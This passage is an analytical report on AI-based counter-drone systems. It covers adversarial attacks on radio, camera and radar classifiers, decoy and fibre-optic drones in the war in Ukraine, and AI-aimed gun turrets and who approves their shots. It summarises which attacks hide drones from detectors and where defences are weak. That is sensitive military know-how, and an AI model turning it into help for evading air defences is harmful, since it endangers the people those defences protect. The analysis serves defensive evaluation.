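The attack did better over the air than in the digital test partly because the two tests were scored differently. The digital test used average precision, which covers all alarm thresholds, so a drone detected with low confidence still adds to the score. The physical test used a single confidence threshold of 0.4 and counted any signal below it as missed. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the hidden signals. The physical test also lacked a run with random noise, so only the digital results show that the choice of signal mattered more than its power.

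The test conditions were very different from those of a real attack. The researchers worked in an office with drones that were switched on but idling, and kept the hidden drone on one fixed radio channel, although many drones change channels during flight. A base needs to detect drones at hundreds of metres or more, and the experiment provides no evidence about those distances.

If the attack did work in the field, it would be hard to notice. Strong jamming can stop a receiver from detecting drones, but the crew can see that something is wrong, whereas during this attack the display would still show other drones correctly. Requiring human approval for each shot would not help, because the crew would not be asked to approve a shot at a drone that raised no alarm.

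### Printed patterns and cameras

The best-known physical attack on a camera detector uses an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that an attacker puts on or near an object. The published tests closest to drone defence had the camera in the air and the target on the ground, the reverse of the arrangement in drone defence.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, photographed cars from the tenth floor of a building and from a drone 60 metres up. They put patches on the roofs of some cars and on the ground around others. In the examples they show, the detector's confidence that an object was present fell from over 0.9 to between 0.29 and 0.40, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would have missed these cars. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) puts the reduction in these tests at 25% to 85%. A 25%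 reduction would lower a score of 0.9 only to about 0.68, and the same system would still detect the car. The attack was also made easier because the researchers had a copy of the detector and designed the patches with photographs of the same street and car park.

In the RAND Corporation study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues got weaker results with a moving vehicle. They drove a Jeep through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). Patches pasted into stored images by software cut detection nearly to zero for all three detectors. Printed patches disrupted the detectors only up to about 100 feet, because above that height the pattern was too small in the image for the camera to resolve. Even at 100 feet, the published examples show the detectors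 marking the Jeep as two objects, which would still have drawn an analyst's attention.

Attacks can work better at close range. Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, attacked a detector with patches on a car that changed with the camera's position. They misled it in up to 90% of video frames over a wide range of angles, and 71% of the time on different car models. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed printed patches in front of people from up to 9 metres away. The attacks weakened as the camera moved away, with the detector's average precision for people rising from 60% to 85%.

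Attacks on camera detectors have also transferred inconsistently between models. According to Du and colleagues, earlier patches that hid people from YOLOv2 did not work well on YOLOv3, which is better at finding small objects. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) notes that differences between cameras can also strongly affect an attack. A change of camera, which made Lenhard and colleagues' drone detectors unreliable, can therefore also make an attack on them unreliable.

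No one appears to have published a test of an adversarial patch on a flying drone filmed from the ground. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of drone detection, also found gaps in dataset coverage of adversarial robustness.

Such an attack would probably be difficult at long range. In the earlier example, a drone 0.3 metres wide was only 3 pixels across at 1 kilometre, too few for any pattern to show. At 100 metres it would be 30 pixels across, but a drone flying at 50 metres a second would then be two seconds from the camera, and the system should have detected it long before. A camera with a stronger lens would resolve the pattern from farther away, so it could be more vulnerable to this attack. These conclusions are inferences from tests on cars and people.

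### Trackers and imaging radar

An attacker can also target the software that tracks an object after it is first detected. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* reports that some printable patches disrupt both detection and the system's ability to keep track of which object is which from frame to frame. *Banshee* (2026) describes an attack that uses sound to make a stabilised camera tracker switch targets. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes a physical attack that makes a camera-based tracking system move closer to the object it is following.

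If a weapon's tracker switched targets after a person had approved the shot, the effect would be the same as if software had confused two crossing tracks. Checking the target's class again just before firing would catch a switch from a drone to a bird, but not from a hostile drone to a friendly one of the same model.

Most adversarial research on radar concerns synthetic aperture radar, which images the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite. The radars that search the sky for drones work differently. *SAIPAS* (2025), which simulates attacks on software that recognises targets in synthetic aperture images, states that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack. *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (2022) presents radio noise designed to mislead another type, ultra-wideband radar, and to adapt to countermeasures.

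Zhang and colleagues simulated adding small metal reflectors to radar images of military vehicles. Placing the reflectors on the vehicles lowered the detector's mean average precision (the average across vehicle types) from 57% to 32%, but scattering them at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its score back to 56%. A reflector also appears as a bright spot, so it might hide a vehicle's type but reveal its location to an analyst.

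### Hiding an object or making it look hostile

In all the physical detection tests, researchers tried to hide something from the detector, which in drone defence would mean missing a hostile drone. To cause a false engagement, an attacker would instead have to make a balloon, a bird or an airliner look like a hostile drone.

| Physical test | Object | Sensor | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
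| Gazit and colleagues | Idling drone | Radio receiver at 3–7 metres | Hide | 71.5–100% of signals missed |
| Du and colleagues | Cars | Cameras about 40 and 60 metres up | Hide | Confidence from over 0.9 to 0.29–0.40 in the examples shown |
| Zhang and colleagues | Moving Jeep | Camera on a drone | Hide | Effective up to about 30 metres |
| Hoory and colleagues | Car | Video camera, wide range of angles | Hide | Misled in up to 90% of frames |
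| Zheng and colleagues | People | Phone camera at 3–9 metres | Hide | Weaker with distance |

Older evidence suggests that the opposite attack, causing a false engagement, is possible in principle. Zhang and colleagues cite a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern made an image classifier label it a rifle. But that classifier only had to name an object in an image. To cause a false engagement, an altered object would also have to fly plausibly enough for the system to keep tracking it, and stay mislabelled until the weapon fired. The RAND team deliberately left this kind of deception to later work, so its reassuring conclusions do not cover false engagements.

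### Defences against attackers who adapt

Many defences work well until the attacker knows about them. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs an attack to get past both the defence and the detector. Results against adaptive attackers matter most for a weapon, because an enemy has a strong reason to learn how it works.

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the developer creates adversarial examples, labels them correctly and adds them to the training data. Gazit and colleagues recommend it for radio detectors, along with software that detects abnormal signals, but tested neither. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) cites earlier work in which it did so for radio classifiers while making them more robust. Nearly all the signals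 a drone detector processes are ordinary, so even a small loss of accuracy on them could cause more errors than the training prevents.

Defences also may not protect against attacks missing from their training data. Zheng and colleagues retrained Adyolo, a defence that uses adversarial training, on a wider range of patches and then tested it on two types it had not seen. Average precision for people rose from 18% to 22% against one type and from 8% to 38% against the other. With NAPGuard, a defence that finds the patches in an image, average precision rose from about 50% to over 70% against both.

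The same study compared 11 defences on images of people, using patches designed with full knowledge of each detector. The best three defences raised average precision from about 31% with no defence to about 76%. Some defences were easy to bypass when the researchers designed attacks specifically against them. PAD resisted these attacks relatively well because it relies on a large, complex model that is hard for an attacker to optimise against. DIFFender, which includes randomness, also resisted them better than some faster methods.

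Both are slow. PAD took about 30 seconds per image and DIFFender about 12, while NutNet, the best defence in the ordinary tests, took less than a tenth of a second. In 30 seconds, a drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres. Faster computers would help, but PAD would have to run hundreds of times faster to process even 10 frames a second. In the physical tests, PAD also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image. If it removed an attacking drone in the same way, the detector would miss it.

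Two other methods, Zmask and Jedi, detect properties that a patch can hardly be effective without, so an attacker who removes those properties also weakens the patch. But the two methods raised average precision only to 57% and 59% in the ordinary tests. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that they work, provided the attacker uses no more than a set number of patches of a set size. In a test with one patch, the two certified defences scored about 69% with one of the detectors, compared with 87% for NutNet. All these figures are for people photographed at close range and may not apply to drones.

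Anomaly detection looks for signs of an attack without changing the detector. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* cites a method that recognised attacks on a drone's guidance with over 90% accuracy. Here too, most warnings could be false if attacks are rare. If one signal in 1,000 was an attack and such a method wrongly flagged 10% of normal signals, fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct.

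### Checks over time and between sensors

*AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026) recommends checking that detections are consistent over time and combining several kinds of sensor. Both ideas are sensible, but such recommendations are much easier to find than tests of such defences against adaptive attackers.

Zhang and colleagues use a calculation to support checks over time. If a patch fooled a camera in 99% of frames, at 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which they consider enough to track it. The argument is weaker for drones. It assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but errors tended to cluster in Luesutthiviboon and colleagues' drone recordings. A drone flying at 50 metres a second would also cover 165 metres between detections. If the software required three detections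 in five frames, as in the earlier example, a 1% chance of detection per frame would satisfy the rule about once in 100,000 sets of five frames.

A better approach is to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. The RAND study illustrates this with an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the collision and discarded the tracking history each time, so it could not predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep the history, and investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision. A counter-drone system that did the same could keep following an object while an attack disrupted its classification, and pass the track to a person.

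Cross-checks between sensors can help because an attack designed for one kind of sensor usually has no effect on another. The interfering signal in the Ben-Gurion experiment would not remove a drone's radar echo, and a printed pattern does not change a vehicle's radio emissions. As with ordinary errors, the benefit depends on the rule for combining the sensors. If an attack hides every drone from the radio receiver and the radar misses 10% of drones, the pair misses 10% when a detection by either sensor is enough, and all of them when both sensors must agree.

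Requiring both sensors to agree is better against an attack that makes a harmless object look hostile, since the attacker would have to fool both. A system could instead let any sensor start a track and trigger a closer look, but require agreement or a person's decision before firing. This would make it harder to hide a drone from detection or to provoke a shot at a harmless object, although a drone that stayed hidden from the second sensor could still escape engagement.

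The Uber case also shows that a majority vote can fail without any attack, since two of the car's three kinds of sensor failed to detect the pedestrian correctly. Zhang and colleagues still expect fusion to defeat most adversarial attacks, because in 2022 these were limited to one kind of sensor. They did not test it against an attacker who targeted several. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tells teams that would attack military AI systems in its tests to consider effects on multiple sensors. Results from such tests would be much better evidence about fusion than the single-sensor studies.

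### How serious is the threat in the field?

One reason to take the threat seriously is that an attacker may need to know little about the classifier. Zhang and colleagues attacked a small image classifier that was 73% accurate on normal images. An attacker with a perfect copy reduced its accuracy to 8%, but one who knew neither its design nor its training data reduced it to 18%. Secrecy therefore gave little protection, though the attacker's own training images were unusually similar to the defender's. The Ben-Gurion experiment showed that a computed radio signal can keep its effect when transmitted through the air, at least across a room.

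Switching between several models to confuse an attacker can make them easier to fool. The RAND team split its training data among three models so that it could replace one if an enemy stole it, but this made each model weaker. Under the attack without inside knowledge, the three models were 10–12% accurate, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

The RAND team nonetheless concluded that hiding attacks pose less risk to the U.S. military than academic research implies, because simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective. One of its experiments compared a computed attack with crude changes to recorded speech. The share of speakers that the software identified correctly fell from 82% to 70% after the computed attack, to 56% after static was added and to 32% when the recording's sampling rate was reduced. However, the computed attack had been designed to fool a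 different kind of software, which transcribes speech, and this weakens the comparison. Against the radio drone detectors, the computed signal was far more effective than random noise at the same power, which had no effect.

A stronger argument for the sceptics is that an attacker does not have to keep the power low. Jamming requires no copy of the detector, and decoys can exhaust a defence even when every sensor works properly. A drone on a pre-programmed route may emit no radio signal to hide. The computed attack is useful mainly to someone who needs a live radio link, faces a defence that relies on radio detection and wants to stay unnoticed. These conditions are narrow, but some sites rely mainly on radio receivers because they are passive and relatively easy to deploy.

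Breaking into the computer that runs the detector may also be easier. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) considers ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system often more practical than mathematical ones for an attacker who can get access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. Cyber defence protects the model and its training data, and an attacker who stole those would get the near-perfect results in the third row of the radio table.

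The clearest recent battlefield case comes from *Zebra Trucks* (June 2026), in which Amos Chapple reported that Russian forces were painting military vehicles in vivid stripes that could hide them from AI-guided Ukrainian drones. According to *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from the Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, the paint makes a truck look unlike the images used to train the classifier. This is deliberate distribution shift. Neither account suggests that the painters computed the stripes to fool a particular model, and they may not have needed to.

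It is not known how well the paint works. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* points out that a human operator still supervises many of these drones, and a person can easily recognise a striped truck. The paint might also fail against a thermal camera. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) notes that its effect depends partly on whether it changes the truck's heat signature. Todd Humphreys of the Texas laboratory expects any one paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life", because developers can retrain the classifier on pictures of painted trucks.

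Retraining works well only after the defender has noticed the attack. A striped truck is conspicuous in a photograph, so analysts can collect examples quickly, but if a drone doesn't appear on a radio display, they have nothing to collect unless another sensor records it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this puts the defender at a disadvantage, and a hidden attack on a base might need to work only once.

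DARPA describes the security risks of AI systems on the battlefield as largely unknown, because nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. For drone defence, the sceptics of adversarial attacks have the stronger case for now, because jamming, decoys and unfamiliar conditions already cause errors without anyone having to compute an attack. But a site that relies on a single radio detector has little protection if someone makes the laboratory attack work at longer range. Adding a radar that can raise the alarm on its own would reduce that risk.

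## Decoy and fibre-optic drones in the war in Ukraine

Russia flies cheap decoys into Ukraine among its armed drones, a tactic that requires no knowledge of the defender's classifiers. The main armed drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia also builds as the Geran, with a warhead of 50 to 90 kilograms. The two main decoys, the Gerbera and the Parodiya, are made of foam or wood and usually carry no warhead. A counter-drone system that labels a Gerbera as a hostile drone is correct, and shooting it down is not a false engagement, but the shot may use up a missile that the crew soon needs for a Shahed.

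Drones steered through an optical fibre send no radio signal, so radio receivers cannot detect them and radio jammers cannot cut their link.

### The share of decoys in Russian raids

The earliest figures are officials' estimates. The Washington Times (2024) reported a British assessment of Russia's launches in November 2024, and ABC News' *Operation False Target* also put decoys at more than half of the drones. *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (Romanenko, 2025) quotes an Air Force spokesman calling the mix "50-50". Since September 2025 Ukraine has published approximate numbers of armed drones, which allow a better calculation of the decoy share. The later rows of the table use counts from *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026), Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV* (2026)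 and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. The decoy figures in these rows include every drone not counted as armed.

| Period | Drones launched | Share of decoys | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | About 2,300 | Up to 60% | British officials |
| February 2025 | Not given | About 50% | Ukrainian Air Force |
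| October–December 2025 | 15,876 | About 40% | Anokhin |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | About 37% | Kyiv Dialogue |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | About 34% | Institute for Science and International Security |

The share of decoys seems to have fallen, although the change in method may explain part of the drop. It may rise again. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* reports Russian plans to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026, which would make decoys 45% of production.

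The mix of armed drones and decoys also changes from night to night. On 5–6 December 2025 Russia launched 653 drones, of which about 300 were armed and the rest, about 54%, were decoys. In smaller, targeted raids, up to 80% can be armed. A system tuned to one night's mix could therefore prioritise targets badly the next night.

Decoys also make the defence look better than it is. Of the 5,131 drones launched in December 2025, 886 hit something. If every other drone counts as stopped, Ukraine stopped 83% of the total. But if armed drones made all the hits, Ukraine stopped only 71% of the armed ones.

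### How closely decoys resemble armed drones

The Parodiya decoy looks like a Shahed on radar and flies at a similar speed, according to Gwara Media's *Russia shifts to massive waves of drone strikes*. An air-defence commander adds in the article that radars can show three or four targets as one. Euromaidan Press' *Missiles can’t stop them all* reports that decoys also look and sound like armed Shaheds, and that crews find them hard to distinguish at first. A Gerbera decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000, against $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed, so Pettyjohn and Campbell's point that a convincing decoy becomes expensive when it has to imitate several signatures seems to apply less here. This may be because a slow propeller drone is easier to imitate than a tank or a missile launcher.

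Observers disagree about whether defenders can tell decoys from attack drones. Frontliner says Ukrainian air defences cannot. But an aviation expert in NV's *Gerbera drones pose little threat to Kyiv unless used in large numbers* argues that crews can recognise Gerberas by their lower speed and typically do not waste missiles on them. Both views may be partly right, since crews could identify a Gerbera by its speed but not a Parodiya. Neither source gives an error rate.

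A drone correctly identified as a decoy can still be dangerous. Some decoys carry up to 5 kilograms of explosives, and Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) notes that others carry reconnaissance equipment. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) has reported that Russian forces use Gerberas with cameras and radio control to chase moving targets.

Russia also makes some armed drones look more important than they are. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* describes mock-ups of the air-to-air missile that a Shahed first carried in late 2025. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronics expert, expects every interceptor unit to go after such an "important" target. Software that ranked targets by their apparent weapons could be fooled in the same way.

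### The cost in ammunition and attention

An interceptor missile can cost several hundred thousand dollars, according to *Drone Saturation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. That is at least a hundred times the price of a Gerbera. CSIS still judges that Ukraine has kept a favourable cost ratio overall, partly by adding cheaper defences. Supply is the more serious problem, because the raids have depleted Ukraine's stock of Western interceptors. CEPA, another research institute, points out that firing also helps the enemy locate crews, missile launchers and radars.

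Decoys also take up people's time. British officials thought one of Russia's aims was to tire air-defence crews. Over the first weekend of November 2024, the Kyiv region spent 20 hours under air alert.

In Anokhin's data, the largest raids generally have the lowest hit rates, sometimes about 5% of all drones launched, compared with 40–50% in raids of 100 to 200. The data do not show that decoys help the armed drones around them to hit, but they also cannot isolate the effect of decoys, because many successful strikes are close to the front or the border, where flights are short. Anokhin thinks the main purpose of the drones in mass raids is to exhaust the defences so that more of the accompanying missiles get through, a benefit to Russia that a count of drone hits would not include.

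A hypothetical raid shows when it is worth trying to tell decoys from armed drones. Suppose 60 armed drones and 40 decoys approach. The defender fires at most one interceptor at each, and 80% of shots succeed. A classifier correctly labels 80% of each type.

| Firing rule | Armed drones stopped with 50 interceptors | Armed drones stopped with 100 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | 24 | 48 |
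| Fire only at drones labelled armed | 34 | 38 |
| Fire first at drones labelled armed, then at the rest | 34 | 48 |

Even a mediocre classifier saves many interceptors for armed drones when interceptors are scarce. If the defender has plenty, however, holding fire on apparent decoys lets through misclassified armed drones that could have been stopped. The classifier's label is therefore more useful for deciding which drones to target first than for ruling any out. Cheap interceptors reduce the need for a classifier, but people below the interception are still at risk.

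### The incursion into Poland

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, Russian drones crossed into Poland over about seven hours. Early official counts were 19 and then 21. Military prosecutors later established that more than 30 had come down in 27 places, according to Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026). They were Gerberas, and most carried no warhead or explosives, though the prosecutors have not published an exact number of decoys. One drone reached a village 300 kilometres from the Belarusian border.

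Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s took off to intercept the drones. Their pilots fired three air-to-air missiles around the village of Wyryki, in eastern Poland, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026). One destroyed the roof of a house. Missiles that missed their targets also hit a farm plot and a patch of forest elsewhere in the region. If these were the other two fired around Wyryki, all three failed to hit a drone. Prosecutors will not say which drones the aircraft shot down that night.

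The owner of the house said that a drone had struck it. A week later, Meduza's *Malfunctioning missile fired from F-16 fell on Polish house* (2025) relayed a Polish newspaper report that an AIM-120 missile from a Polish F-16 had lost guidance and failed to explode. A year later, prosecutors found instead that a Dutch F-35 had fired the missile, an AIM-9X Sidewinder, and that its warhead had exploded on hitting the house. The blast also damaged neighbouring buildings and two cars but injured nobody, as hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026) reports.

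Whether the missile missed or malfunctioned is still not public. The Polish news site Onet cited sources who blamed a technical fault shortly after launch. The explanation may be in the classified part of the prosecutors' decision.

At the prices above, three missiles would have cost about a million dollars, while three Gerberas cost less than $10,000. According to Rzeczpospolita's sources, investigators lean toward the view that Russia wanted to test Polish procedures and make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. If so, the drones could serve both purposes without carrying explosives.

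The argument for firing was still reasonable, given what the commander could have known. In raids on Ukraine at the time, more than half of the drones were armed. General Roman Polko told Rzeczpospolita that the drones might have flown on to arms factories or apartment blocks in Lublin, although he also thought fighter jets and their missiles were poorly suited to the job. Prosecutors closed the case, finding that the commander who gave the order and the pilots had acted lawfully.

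People made these decisions, but an automated system would face the same choice. A high score for "hostile drone" would not justify a shot by itself. The software would also need to estimate the chance that the drone was armed, what lay along its path, and where a failed missile would land. It might be safer to follow a probable Gerbera over farmland until it ran out of fuel, while a small chance of a 50-kilogram warhead could justify firing over a city.

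### Drones steered through an optical fibre

*20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones rose from about a fifth of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard to 70% by September 2026. This figure covers one Ukrainian force, so it does not measure how many such drones Ukrainian defenders face. Russia was also expanding their use. In autumn 2025, ISW reported that Russian developers were adding fibre to cheaper drones so that Russian forces could strike more often at longer range.

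Without a radio signal, the defender often loses the first warning of a small drone and the means of locating its operator. Radar, cameras and microphones can still detect the aircraft. In the tests on ordinary small drones described earlier, airport radar detected them at about 500 metres, an infrared camera at up to 1,000 metres and microphones at 100 metres, though the microphones were already less accurate at that range. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 500 metres in 25 seconds and 100 metres in 5.

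These figures come from different tests with different definitions of success, and none used a fibre-optic drone. Radars designed for small drones should do better than airport radar. Microphone networks may help less than their size suggests. Cazalet (2026), in *A closer look at Lithuania’s Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system*, describes a Ukrainian network that Lithuania has deployed, with the Geran-2 as a main target. A small electric drone is much quieter than a Geran, so sensors spaced to detect Gerans could easily miss it.

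Sensor fusion then depends on the remaining sensors, and a rule that requires the radio receiver to agree misses every fibre-optic drone.

A fusion model can also misclassify drones that emit no radio signal. Suppose half of the small objects near a position are drones and half are birds, and the receiver detects every drone that is not on a fibre. If a fifth of the drones use fibre, a silent object has a 17% chance of being a drone, and if 70% do, the chance is 41%. A model trained on the earlier mix would classify too many silent objects as birds, even if its radar and camera worked as well as before. The Patriot crews faced the opposite problem in 2003, when a missing transponder reply made a friendly aircraft look hostile.

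Losing the jammer also makes mistakes more serious, because a gun or an interceptor is more likely than a jammer to destroy a friendly drone. Defenders therefore need more reliable identification just as they lose one of the sensors they use for it.

Physical barriers do not need to detect or classify drones. Chapple's *'Smart Barbed Wire'* describes a fence-like device that Ukraine now uses to snag and cut the cables of fibre-optic drones. The device can protect only the places where troops have installed it.

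### How quickly attackers and defenders adapt

In 2026, Ukraine countered the Shahed mainly with interceptor drones, which cost less than most air-defence missiles. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones* that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55% from February to March. By May, interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russia then increased its launches of jet-powered drones from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July.

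Ukraine intercepted 92% of Shaheds in May but only 83% in August, according to figures in the Conflict Intelligence Team's *Dispatch, Sep 3–7, 2026* (2026). The dispatch attributes the decline to the smaller share of conventional drones, which Ukraine had learned to counter. A defence can therefore intercept a smaller share of drones even when its equipment and crews are as good as before.

Ukraine had partly recovered by October. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 2, 2026* (2026) gives an interception rate of 66% for jet-powered drones, up from 50–60% in the summer, compared with 89% for piston-engine drones. New jet-powered interceptors may explain some of the improvement. The overall rate is less certain, because Ukraine's General Staff reported shooting down 75% of drones launched in October, while Air Force data give 84%. The General Staff also counted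 more strike drones (6,473) than the Air Force counted drones of all kinds, including decoys (6,158), so the two totals can't be combined to calculate October's decoy share.

Jet drones leave less time for every step before a shot. At their reported top speed of 600 kilometres an hour, they cover a kilometre in 6 seconds. By the time their sound reaches a microphone a kilometre away, they have flown almost half that distance. In November, ISW warned that some jet drones might also get past acoustic sensors by making their final approach silently (Vivdych, 2026, *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past*).

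These accounts describe changes in drones and interceptors, so they give only indirect evidence about how fast developers must update software and training data. Launches of jet drones more than quadrupled in a month. If developers had started collecting data in June and needed three months to label it and to retrain, test and install a classifier, the update would have arrived in September, after the summer's surge. Faster updates would help, but each shortcut in testing increases the risk that the new model will be worse at recognising older drones, even if it recognises the new one better.

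An attacker can also make training data out of date without building a new drone. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences* reports that Russia responded to interceptor drones by flying its drones low again, where background clutter makes interception harder. Clutter also affects cameras. The infrared detector that Lenhard and colleagues tested missed drones about three times as often in urban scenes as against the sky. Russia could change its drones' altitude from one raid to the next, while Ukrainian developers would need new recordings to measure how much accuracy their classifiers had lost.

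## AI-aimed gun turrets in Kyiv and the US Marine Corps

Most of Ukraine's interceptor drones are too slow to catch jet-powered drones, according to *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* (Farrell, 2026). One of Ukraine's answers is a heavy machine gun aimed by software. On 4 October 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Kyiv already had more than 12 gun turrets and that the surrounding region would get eight more, according to *Kyiv starts installing turrets to defend against jet-powered drones* (Meduza, 2026). The next day, Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said that turrets had shot down jet-powered drones, including the Geran-5. UNITED24 (2026), the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, identifies the Kyiv turrets as a Ukrainian model called Sky Sentinel.

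The U.S. Marine Corps chose a similar weapon, Bullfrog, in July 2026. It is a lighter machine gun on a robotic mount, made by the American company Allen Control Systems. Software aims both weapons, but published accounts differ on how much else it does.

### How a radar hands a target to a camera

A radar watches a wide area but usually can't locate a small aircraft precisely enough for a machine gun, so it passes the track to a camera on the turret, which turns toward the expected position. Software finds the aircraft in the image, follows it from frame to frame and predicts where it will be when the bullets arrive. *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*, an article on the fundraiser's news site, UNITED24 Media, describes this sequence for Sky Sentinel.

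Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an Air Force reserve officer who works in the defence industry, explains in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) that the method depends on a stable radar track. If the radar loses the drone after the camera has found it, the camera may be able to continue alone. If the radar loses it earlier, the camera has to search. At 400 kilometres an hour, a drone covers about 330 metres in three seconds. Seen from a turret 2 kilometres to one side, it moves more than 9 degrees, almost the full width of the 11-degree camera view in the earlier example. Software can predict where the drone went, but the prediction fails if the drone turned.

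In fog or low cloud, the radar may still follow a drone that the camera can't detect. The system can then warn people, but it lacks the precise measurement it needs to aim. UNITED24 says the turrets detect targets even in challenging weather, whereas Serowik (2026), in *Sky Sentinel*, a U.S. Army paper, lists vulnerability to bad weather among the system's limitations. Both could be true, since detecting a drone by radar is easier than aiming at it with a camera. A buyer should give more weight to Serowik, who recommends that the U.S. Army adopt similar weapons and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate their faults.

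The handover from radar to camera can also go wrong when both sensors work. The camera searches near the position supplied by the radar, where there may be more than one aircraft. Ukrainian fighter jets, helicopters and interceptor drones hunt the same targets as the turrets, so a friendly aircraft can be close behind a Geran when the Geran comes within range. If the target is a jet drone, a simple minimum-speed filter would exclude birds but not a friendly jet.

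### Who approves a shot in Kyiv

Accounts conflict on whether Sky Sentinel needs a person's approval to fire. In May 2025 UNITED24 Media wrote that the turret works "all on its own", including distinguishing birds from Shaheds and calculating where to shoot. Kyiv Post quoted the developers as saying that it needs only radar data and then detects, tracks and fires autonomously. But ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, writes that a person must authorise it to fire, to reduce the likelihood of error. By October 2026 UNITED24 Media was describing an operator who "simply monitors" the system while the turret aims.

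The simplest explanation is that the software can fire by itself and the military has chosen to require approval at least some of the time. This is a guess, because neither Zelensky nor Ihnat said in published remarks which mode the Kyiv turrets use. If the operator only monitors, the system is operator-supervised, and the operator has a few seconds to notice a mistake and stop it. In 2003, one Patriot crew had about a minute and still fired at a friendly aircraft.

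Other Ukrainian turrets clearly require an operator's approval. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Turrets to Shoot Down Drones Using Fiber Optics* (2026) describes one that more than ten units were using at the front in May. Its software detects, tracks and aims at the drone, and the operator then confirms by pressing a button.

Public sources also do not describe the Kyiv turrets' firing sectors or how they avoid friendly aircraft. Khrapchynskyi says that they fire strictly into the air at moving targets, but does not describe a safeguard. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, so hitting an airliner is not the main worry, but the crews still need to know where Ukrainian aircraft are. This may be hard to arrange. In early November the defence minister was still discussing the possibility of linking different missile systems into one network, according to the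 Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026).

### Bullfrog and the question of people as targets

The Marine Corps wants Bullfrog for L-MADIS, a mobile counter-drone system carried on two small all-terrain vehicles. The first contract pays $6.2 million for a prototype, according to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026), so the Marines have not yet fielded Bullfrog on L-MADIS. The U.S. Army and Navy are already deploying other Bullfrogs. The gun has an effective range of 800 metres, and the maker says it can engage drones from the smallest class up to roughly the size of a Shahed.

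Bullfrog's software finds, identifies and tracks a target by itself, but an operator must approve the shot. The operator can refuse, so TechSpot goes too far in objecting that approval means little once the software has selected and recommended the target. But the value of that approval depends on what the operator can see. With the camera in the earlier example, a drone 0.3 metres wide would be about 4 pixels across at 800 metres, enough to confirm that something is there but not what it is or whose. A Shahed, with a wingspan of about 2.5 metres, would be some 30 pixels across at the same distance, so approval from the image alone would mean more for a Shahed over Kyiv than for a small quadcopter. In either case, the operator would judge better with a list of friendly flights as well as the image.

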